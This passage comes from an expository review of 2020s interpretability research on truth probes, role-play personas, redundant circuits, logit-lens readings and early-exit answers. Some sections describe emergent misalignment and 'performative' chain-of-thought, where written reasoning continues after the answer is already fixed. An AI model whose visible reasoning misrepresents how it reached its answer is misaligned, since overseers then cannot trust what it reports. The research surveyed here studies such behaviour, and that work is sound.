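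Averaged across the three models, the probe's *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the *K* of the best method using the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On about 7% of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the correct answer from the dataset a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one.

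The probe's success doesn't show that it measures what the model believes. It scored the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", below 0.5, so it would have rejected that answer if judging it alone. It was also trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers, so it may combine information in a way the model never does. Gekhman and colleagues also note that their definition of knowledge leaves out related facts. For example, they did not check whether Gemma knew that the B58 is a bus.

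Unequal training is a bigger problem in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sorted user requests into eight classes by what each requires, such as looking something up, doing a calculation or changing a booking. Probes on four open models identified the class correctly for 92.5–94.8% of 920 requests, and the models did substantially worse when asked to classify the same requests in words. But the probes had learned the researchers' classes from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw four examples.

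### A skewed threshold between yes and no

Some apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the model's logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the very small model Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid, most often a reversal of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

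A probe on its activations did far better. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, it scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. This looks like a striking case of a model that knows more than it says. The researchers then looked at the margin between the model's two possible answers:

*m* = logit of YES − logit of NO

The model answers YES whenever the margin *m* is above zero. The margin was higher for the valid conclusion in 89% of such pairs, so most of the information the probe found had reached the output. But *m* was above zero on every trial, so the model always answered YES. To use made-up numbers, if a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.4, the model would rank them correctly but answer YES to both.

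Moving the threshold solves most of the problem. For each of their 30 logical structures, Villuri and colleagues chose a single cut-off, about 2.93, using the other 29 and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. It shifted the margins to centre on zero, largely preserved their order, and raised accuracy to about 82%.

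A skewed threshold also explains much of a model's sensitivity to wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and answer order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking varied much less. A constant lean towards YES affects the answer but contains no information about any particular conclusion, so it would be odd to say that Qwen3-0.6B believed all 600 invalid conclusions because of it.

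The larger models needed less correction. Qwen3-4B was already 93% accurate, and the probe was only one percentage point better than the margin at ranking pairs. Qwen3-8B scored only 85%, mainly because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94%. The probe still had a small advantage in both models. On the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B judged wrongly, the probe was right 63% of the time, so some information seems to get lost before the output.

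Much of the probe's success in this study did not depend on the logic. A probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly with the premises removed, because negating a sentence often makes it less plausible regardless of the premises. The premises made a large difference only when the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped (92% correct with the premises and 59% without).

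The threshold explanation doesn't transfer easily to Gekhman and colleagues' results. Their measure compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every answer's score would leave *K* unchanged. The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues tested logical verification rather than recall of obscure facts, in models of up to eight billion parameters. Still, their study shows that a wrong yes-or-no answer, even one that contradicts an accurate probe, may reflect a bias in the reply rather than a second belief about the facts.

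When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The small models often failed by writing fragments, so a probe could succeed by detecting fragments rather than truth.

### Truth probes during role-play

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through a luminiferous ether, as many nineteenth-century scientists thought, but deny it when answering as an assistant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether the model's internal representation of truth changes along with its answers. The paper tests ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B.

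The researchers collected false claims that each character would have accepted and scored them with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. In a separate test, they presented one of these claims as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

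The lightest method they used to induce a character was a prompt describing it. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. A deeper method, which they call character training, taught the model to prefer responses based on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more generally.

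| Training method | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time, but it also had little effect on the truth representation. The fine-tuned models played their parts convincingly too, and often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. They still defended 65% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted, so they weren't just giving in whenever they were challenged. These results are consistent with a model that has a single view of the facts and is playing a character, and they are some of the better evidence that incompatible answers need not come from incompatible beliefs.

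Character training makes that division less clear. Models trained this way also denied modern truths that their characters would have rejected, 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The persona seems to have begun to affect what the model treats as true. The row for emergent misalignment is not directly comparable, because its probe score comes from false statements about historical atrocities and the people responsible, while its other two figures cover a wider range of claims.

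The probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Their results give some reason to suspect this. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average after fine-tuning, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Claims that educated people once accepted appear in many books and sound plausible, which could raise their scores even in a model that firmly rejects them.

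The researchers mostly scored each claim as a statement in the user's message rather than when the character asserted it, though they report similar results with the claim in the model's own turn. The probe also predicted behaviour only modestly well. In the fine-tuned models, the chance of defending a false claim rose from about 7% when the claim's probe score was one standard deviation below average to 27% when it was one standard deviation above.

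## Repeated circuit searches and how many mechanisms they find

Researchers who report "the circuit" for a task have often run only one search. Repeating the search can produce a different set of connections that does the task equally well. The model may contain several mechanisms for the task, or the different sets may be descriptions of the same mechanism.

### How a circuit search works

A circuit search treats the model as a network in which each attention head and MLP is a node, connected to any later node that can read its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 such connections. The researcher then chooses a task with many similar prompts. The most studied task is indirect object identification, where the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary".

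One method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Faster methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and keep the connections with the highest estimates. Other methods give every connection an adjustable switch and train the switches to preserve the answer with as few left on as possible. Removing a connection means replacing its activity with zeros or with activity from an altered prompt, for example one with different names.

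Researchers judge the result partly by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces:

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and "empty" means every connection carries activity from an altered prompt. Some studies report the circuit's accuracy instead. Sparsity is how few of the model's connections the circuit keeps. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, so two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 overlap by 50/150, or 33%.

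### Different circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits, penalizing connections that earlier circuits had used. For the Mary and John task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each 100% accurate with all other connections set to zero. The two shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, mostly about grammar, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

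Across 20 searches on the Mary and John task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit and 20 appeared in all of them, so the penalty isn't the main source of the variety.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for one task are active at the same time. But their results cast doubt on whether the two circuits are separate mechanisms that can each do the task when the other is removed. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the leftover connections disrupt the second circuit once the first is gone. The circuits also share many heads and MLPs and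 differ mainly in how these are connected.

The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits were over 90% accurate by themselves. Three of them, running from the input through the first MLP and head L10H7 to the output, were 87% accurate on their own. L10H7 is one of the heads that suppress copying in the iPhone prompts. With so few connections, it receives nothing that could guide its attention, so it presumably attends to every word equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the scores of the words it attends to would lower John's more. If so, the three connections can produce the answer by crudely counting words, which may not be how the full model does it.

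The variety also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the search has to preserve. Chen and colleagues tried another method that trains switches. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the method had to preserve only the answer to the task, and by 34% when it had to preserve the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Why many circuits are to be expected

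Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when different circuits must exist, and its core is a counting argument. Suppose a model has 40 connections and a circuit keeps ten of them. There are 847,660,528 possible circuits. If a researcher measures two logits and rounds each to one of 1,000 values, there are only a million possible results, so an average of about 848 circuits share each one. In general, if *E* is the number of connections, *s* the number a circuit keeps, *r* the number of values each measurement can take and *D* the number of measurements, two circuits must give the same rounded result whenever

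C(*E*, *s*) > *r*^*D*

where C(*E*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* connections from *E*. If enough circuits share a result, some pair of them will have few connections in common. The small differences hidden by rounding won't change the answer as long as the model's preferred answer leads the next by a wide enough margin.

The theorem assumes that the connections' effects roughly add up, as if they didn't interact. It also assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's, because counting alone shows only that two circuits match each other, and both could be wrong. *D* grows with the number of test prompts, so the guarantee fails for a large enough test set.

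The counting argument does not depend on what the model has learned. Even a model with one mechanism made of thousands of small contributions could yield many different circuits, because many subsets of those contributions would be enough to preserve the answer.

### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

A better way to tell whether two circuits are different mechanisms is to run each on the prompts used to find the other. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in five Pythia models, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. (Jingcheng Niu also co-wrote the study by Chen and colleagues.) In the task, the model is given a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must give the next word. The researchers made one set of prompts from words in each of four frequency ranges, plus a mixed set, and ran three searches on each set in each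 model, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different frequency ranges overlapped by an average of 37%. Circuits from repeated searches within one range overlapped by 39%, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

To see whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five sets of prompts and added those found for only one set. In Pythia-1.4b, the average gain in accuracy on the other sets was 97% as large as the gain on that set. Connections that appear to be specialised for rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones. When the researchers swapped internal activity between prompts from different frequency ranges, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activity at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest.

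Such a test could also miss real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that had two mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule to follow, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating most of the attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. Circuits found in repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked interchangeably. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

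These tiny models were much simpler than a pretrained model, in which two mechanisms may be less clearly separated, but the control makes it more credible that the copying circuits in Pythia are versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations for the variety: an unstable search, many equivalent ways to cut one mechanism down to a small circuit, and independent routes within the model. They have direct evidence for the first two, but their results are only compatible with the third.

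### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

A search can also find too few mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combined addition problems with prompts that list which item is in which box and end with a question about what one box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found using only addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box prompts, and a circuit found using only box prompts scored 0.12 on addition. But a search on an equal mixture produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. Someone who didn't know the data was mixed could easily have concluded that there was one mechanism.

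The same thing might happen within an ordinary task if the model handles some of the task's prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then tested in three models whether a circuit found on one variant transferred to another. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

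| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. But the overall figure of 43 successes in 136 pairs depends heavily on the box task, which supplied three-quarters of them. The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are ambiguous, because one mechanism could include the other. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms.

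The results are closer to those of Bayat Makou and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Completing a repeated sequence is much like their copying task, where every circuit transferred in both directions. The number of mechanisms a search finds seems to depend partly on the task.

For the Mary and John task, part of the difference comes from the order of the names. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They found that GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups, according to whether the right answer was the first or second name. A head in layer 9 moves the name to the output in both groups, but the signals it receives from earlier parts differ. These signals mark the right answer as the second item in a pair when it comes second, and carry more general cues about repeated structure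 when it comes first. These descriptions of the signals are tentative because another language model wrote them.

Chen and colleagues saw a related pattern when they barred their searches from using any of the three connections described above. No circuit for the whole task exceeded 80% accuracy, but searches restricted to one order of names still found accurate circuits.

The two name orders therefore seem to use partly different mechanisms that share a head, so the overlap between circuits can understate or overstate how much their mechanisms differ.

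### How the choice of parts affects the result

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, about 89% of the parts in a typical example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the other examples. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Much of each circuit therefore consisted of parts that the model needs for almost any task.

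Circuits made of individual MLP neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task but varied between examples. Ablating a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than ablating another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The search method also affected which circuit was found. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits of heads and MLPs that overlapped by 23%, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits that overlapped by 56%. A count of circuits is hard to interpret if the circuits depend more on the method than on the task.

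In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons for each question and measured the effect of all 4,096 possible subsets, so finding the best subset did not depend on a search. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but a model can be made to say Simba by copying in the neurons' activity from a question about who the main character is.

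Across three small models, the full group of 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping subsets could each do this alone. This was much more common when the original answer had a small lead (13 of 15 questions) than when it had a large one (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. Apparent redundancy can therefore reflect how easy an answer is to overturn. The groups had similar effects on rephrased questions but much weaker effects on other questions.

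A separate experiment on capital cities shows how an ablation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. These neurons were active at nearly the same level whatever the question, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular country or city.

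### Backup behaviour and ablation

Ablation can also understate what a part does, because other parts may make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer often compensated. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of the leading answer.

Suppose one head adds 3 to Warsaw's logit and a later head adds 1. If ablating the first head makes the second add 3 instead, Warsaw's logit falls by only 1, a third of what the first head contributed. Redundancy also affects methods that remove connections one at a time. If either of two routes is enough on its own, the search can discard whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. This may be one reason Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC when they changed only the order in which it tested the heads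 in each layer.

An ablation may change a model's answer less than expected because opposing heads weaken, rather than because a backup switches on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that, in the Mary and John task, some heads already oppose the main signal in the unmodified model. When an ablation weakens that signal, the opposition weakens too, which offsets part of the effect. These heads can oppose the leading answer without supporting any particular alternative, so they aren't necessarily evidence of a conflicting belief.

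### What would show a conflict

These studies selected most of their circuits for preserving the model's answer. Finding 20 circuits that all answer "Mary" is at most evidence of redundancy. The search would reject a circuit that favoured "John", so these experiments could not have found a conflict even if there was one.

To test for conflict, researchers would look for two circuits on the same prompts, one that favours Warsaw as the capital of Poland and another that favours London. Both would have to be active in the unmodified model, and strengthening either should shift the model's answer towards the city that circuit favours. With so many possible circuits, some selection of connections might produce almost any answer, so as a control the researchers should also search for a circuit that favours Lisbon, an answer that neither the prompt nor the model's training supports. If they find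 one just as easily, the London circuit is little evidence of conflict.

Passing these tests would show that the two circuits are rival pathways, but the London circuit might only be copying a word from the prompt. To show that the model has conflicting beliefs, strengthening either circuit would also have to change related answers, such as where the Polish parliament meets, to match the capital that the circuit promotes.

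## Early readings from intermediate layers and unfinished reasoning

Researchers can read an answer out of a model before it has finished, either at an intermediate layer or partway through its written reasoning. The early answer often differs from the final one, and is sometimes right when the final one is wrong. The model may have held two competing answers and output only one. Alternatively, the computation may have been unfinished, or the reading method may have produced an answer that the model never had.

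### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it had come from the last one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, give the formula as

logits at layer ℓ = *W* · LayerNorm(*h*ℓ)

Here *h*ℓ is the residual stream at the last token after ℓ layers, LayerNorm is the rescaling step, and *W* is the matrix of output weights that the model normally applies after its last layer. If ℓ is the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual logits.

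Because the stream is a running total, the lens shows what the model would output if every later layer added nothing. In the invented example of Warsaw and London, suppose the memory pathway writes in layer 10 and the context pathway in layer 20. The lens gives Warsaw 95% after layer 10 and London 62% after layer 20. The reading changes because the context pathway has added its contribution, without any part of the model revising an earlier answer. The early reading is what the model would output with the context pathway ablated.

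A trained probe can often find the right answer in layers where the lens can't. Halawi and colleagues argue that success with the lens means more, because it shows that the answer is already in the form the model uses for its output. But the lens misses information that the model holds in another form and converts later.

In the mid-2010s, engineers began to use intermediate answers to save computation, letting a network stop at the first layer whose answer had high enough confidence. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied this technique, known as early exit, to text generation, and produced text up to three times faster with quality close to the full model's.

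### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues used the lens to study how models respond to false examples. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, followed by a new item to classify. In one version every label was correct, and in another every label was wrong in a consistent way, for example with every vegetable labeled "sport". The study covered 11 models and 14 datasets, plus a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals.

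In the early layers, the lens was about equally accurate with true and false examples. At a particular depth the two accuracies diverged sharply, with accuracy tending to keep rising for true examples and falling for false ones. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. An answer read after layer 16 was more accurate than the full model's on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

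To find out which parts were responsible, they switched off the attention heads, the MLPs or both in all the later layers (those after layer 16 in GPT-J and after layer 32 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX). The table shows average accuracy.

| Switched off in the later layers | GPT-J, false examples | GPT-J, true examples | GPT-NeoX, false examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% | 45.2% |
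| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 44.4% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers entirely. In GPT-NeoX, none of the changes was larger than the measurement error.

Some of GPT-J's late heads attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new item. When the new item is "beet", one such head attends to the label "sport" after other vegetables and raises the score of "sport". Removing the five heads that did this most, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over the 14 datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect. Halawi and colleagues chose the five using only the toy dataset, so these heads seem to copy labels in general.

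Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model knows the right answer but gives the wrong one. Their results only partly support this. Even with its late layers switched off, GPT-J was much less accurate after false examples than after true ones, so its earlier layers did not contain all the correct answers. The false examples also follow a consistent rule, so a model that calls a beet a sport could be following that rule without believing that a beet is a sport.

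The model might also have learned "sport" as a new name for vegetables, in which case there would be no conflict. To check this, the researchers replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in a set of film reviews with "A" and "B". With the new labels, early exit still did better than the full model, but it beat random guessing only with the original ones. The earlier layers therefore seem to use what the model learned about these words in training, and the later heads add the conflicting pattern from the prompt, which makes this a context-memory conflict.

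Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, turned the finding into a safeguard. Their method stops at the first layer whose confidence in an answer exceeds a threshold. If no layer is confident enough, the model ignores the context and answers from the question alone. They choose the threshold using test cases with known answers, by measuring

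loss = error with the context − error without it

The loss is positive when the context does harm and negative when it helps. The user sets a limit, and the method picks a threshold that should keep the average loss below it. In experiments with five models and nine tasks, the average loss stayed within the limit. On a reading-comprehension task, the method switched to the no-context answer for 3.0% of questions with a misleading passage and 0.9% of questions with a helpful one. When it switched because of a misleading passage, the no-context answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

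Wynn and colleagues had to prohibit exits in the first half of the layers because early layers often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. High confidence at an intermediate layer is therefore not a sign that the reading has found what the model "really" thinks.

### Correcting errors with the right answer in hand

*RAEE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger claim for intermediate layers. It reports that when RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, gave a wrong final answer, the output of some intermediate layer could correct it 90.66% of the time on average, "if we can exit properly". But this figure comes from searching for a layer that gives the right answer, which requires already knowing that answer, and with enough layers to choose from, random guessing would do just as well.

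Suppose the task is to say whether a film review is positive or negative, and a model has four intermediate layers that each toss a coin. All four are wrong with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. At least one is therefore right 15 times out of 16, or 94% of the time, although none of them contains any information about the review. In general, if each of *n* independent guesses has probability *p* of being right, then

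P(at least one is right) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Independent guesses | Two possible answers | Six possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 94% | 52% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 23 | over 99.9% | 98% |

RoBERTa-Large has 23 layers before its last. Each adds only a little to the stream it receives, so their readings are far from independent and are worth many fewer than 23 separate guesses. But on a two-way question, four independent coin tosses would be enough to push the chance of at least one right answer above 90.66%. Those four tosses would also give at least one wrong answer on 94% of the reviews that the final layer got right. Counting the errors that earlier layers could correct, but not the right answers they could spoil, makes early exit seem to have no downside.

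A fair test has to choose the layer without using the correct answer. Huang and colleagues' method does this by finding the 12 training examples most similar to the new item, then exiting at the layer that did best on those. On film reviews, it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. Correcting 90.66% of the errors on that dataset would have raised accuracy to 98.5%.

Across eight tasks, the average score rose from 54.1 to 63.4, although the score on customer reviews fell from 79.6 to 68.1. Some of the largest gains came on tasks where the full model was close to guessing. Accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, for example, rose from 51% to 84%. Intermediate layers may contain useful information that the last layer loses, but the gains could also come from the labels on the training examples. Suppose layer 9 classifies almost every sentence as subjective and layer 15 classifies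 almost every sentence as objective. Given a sentence that resembles objective training examples, the method would choose layer 15 and be right, even though neither layer can tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

### Answers that come before the end of the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. For these models, early exit can also mean cutting the written reasoning short. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of finding the answer partway through, using multiple-choice questions and two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B:

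- They cut off the reasoning and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict which letter it would eventually choose, whether or not that letter was correct.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

Sometimes the probe and the forced answer match the model's eventual choice long before the outside reader can predict it. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer.

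They measured it by comparing how quickly the probe and the outside reader became more accurate as the text grew. A value near zero means the two improved at the same rate, as they should if the written steps produce the answer. A high value means the outside reader was catching up with an answer the probe could already decode. MMLU-Redux consists mostly of questions that need only recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

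| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Both models reasoned more performatively on the easier questions, but the contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had been over 90% confident in one of them from the start. When the model was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been correct in Python 2. The model then wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A probe can therefore be confident early on in an answer that the model later rejects.

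According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The pattern is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, where they made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, and 4.5% of steps in the rest.

Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe was 95% confident shortened it by 68% and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. Most of the text on these questions evidently was not needed to reach the answer.

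Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer becomes fixed. They cut the reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest value of

*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

Every piece of reasoning has a boundary by this definition, so the informative result is that the change is usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary generally came well before the end of the text, often after 13–23% of it in Gemma 4 and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

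Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, while Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect. One likely reason is that Scalena and colleagues discarded every problem the model could already solve without reasoning, and reasoning is most likely to be performative on those problems.

The researchers tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems, each by at most five, and forcing the model to give a new answer.

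| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged after altering numbers up to the boundary | Answer unchanged after altering numbers beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the earlier part, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no later sentences to help it recover. When they altered the later part, they left the earlier part intact. Heavy alterations to the later part still changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that text.

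Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes gave a different answer with fairly high confidence, and separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same provisional answers. These answers come closest to rival opinions, but they appear one after another as the text grows, and only because the researchers made the model answer each time they cut off its reasoning. The model may have been giving its latest intermediate result, as a student interrupted halfway through a long calculation might.

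### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A probe can also succeed because the model is about to write a candidate answer. Reasoning often mentions several possible answers, and just before each mention the activations must contain the information needed to produce it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this explanation with synthetic logic puzzles. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the final answer was 18% accurate, no better than chance, sixteen tokens before the model named that answer in its conclusion, and 86% accurate one token before.

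Han and colleagues then examined activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer.

| Model | Accuracy for the next candidate (chance) | Accuracy for the final answer (chance) |
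|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% (23%) | 22% (19%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% (24%) | 24% (19%) |

The probes could detect the upcoming wrong name, but almost nothing about the final answer. To check this result, the researchers added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. Even a weak signal made the probes more accurate, so they would probably have detected a real signal of the same form. They could still have missed one in a different form.

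Another result from Han and colleagues limits their own objection. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B and used a probe that, like Boppana and colleagues', draws on all the reasoning so far. This time the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe predicted the final answer with accuracy about 40 percentage points above the baseline. When the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

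An upcoming mention can't fully explain early readings like these. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and Han and colleagues could not establish which difference mattered because some of the probes in their follow-up failed to train. Even a genuine early reading of the final answer may be only a forecast, just as someone who knows a friend well can predict the friend's order before the friend has opened the menu.

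It is possible to avoid trained probes altogether. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculated how likely the model itself would be to write each answer at a given point:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Qwen3-4B answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, in a fixed format that ended with a verdict. In the main tests, δ settled on the eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict could be read in the text. δ counted as settled when the model gave that answer at least 88% of the probability shared between yes and no, and δ did not switch sides again before the verdict.

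The model got only 84% of the questions right on a task that asked which of two sums was larger. When δ settled, it still always matched the answer the model went on to give, even when that answer was wrong. So on this task, the early preference was the same answer at an earlier stage, not a correct belief that the written answer overrode.

### Unfinished computations and rival answers

An early reading that differs from the final answer may be a step towards it. When Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, it represents 14 (8 + 6) before it reaches February. The 14 is an intermediate result rather than a competing belief about the month. Reading methods can also produce an answer where the model has none. If the only options are "positive" and "negative", the reading will favour one of them at every layer, including layers that have not yet processed the relevant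 words.

Removing a model's late components can test whether an early reading is just an unfinished computation. If it is, removing them should make the answers less accurate. When GPT-J was given examples with false labels, removing the late attention heads made its answers more accurate, so the early reading was more than an unfinished version of the final one. This is good evidence of competing pathways in GPT-J, but not of competing beliefs, since the late heads were only copying labels from the prompt.

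For written reasoning, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether the signal that the logit lens reads affects the answer. They applied the lens after each step of reasoning in nine open models. In some of these models, they then altered the residual stream along the direction *d* that raises the correct answer's score:

new *h* = *h* − α(*h* · *d*)*d*

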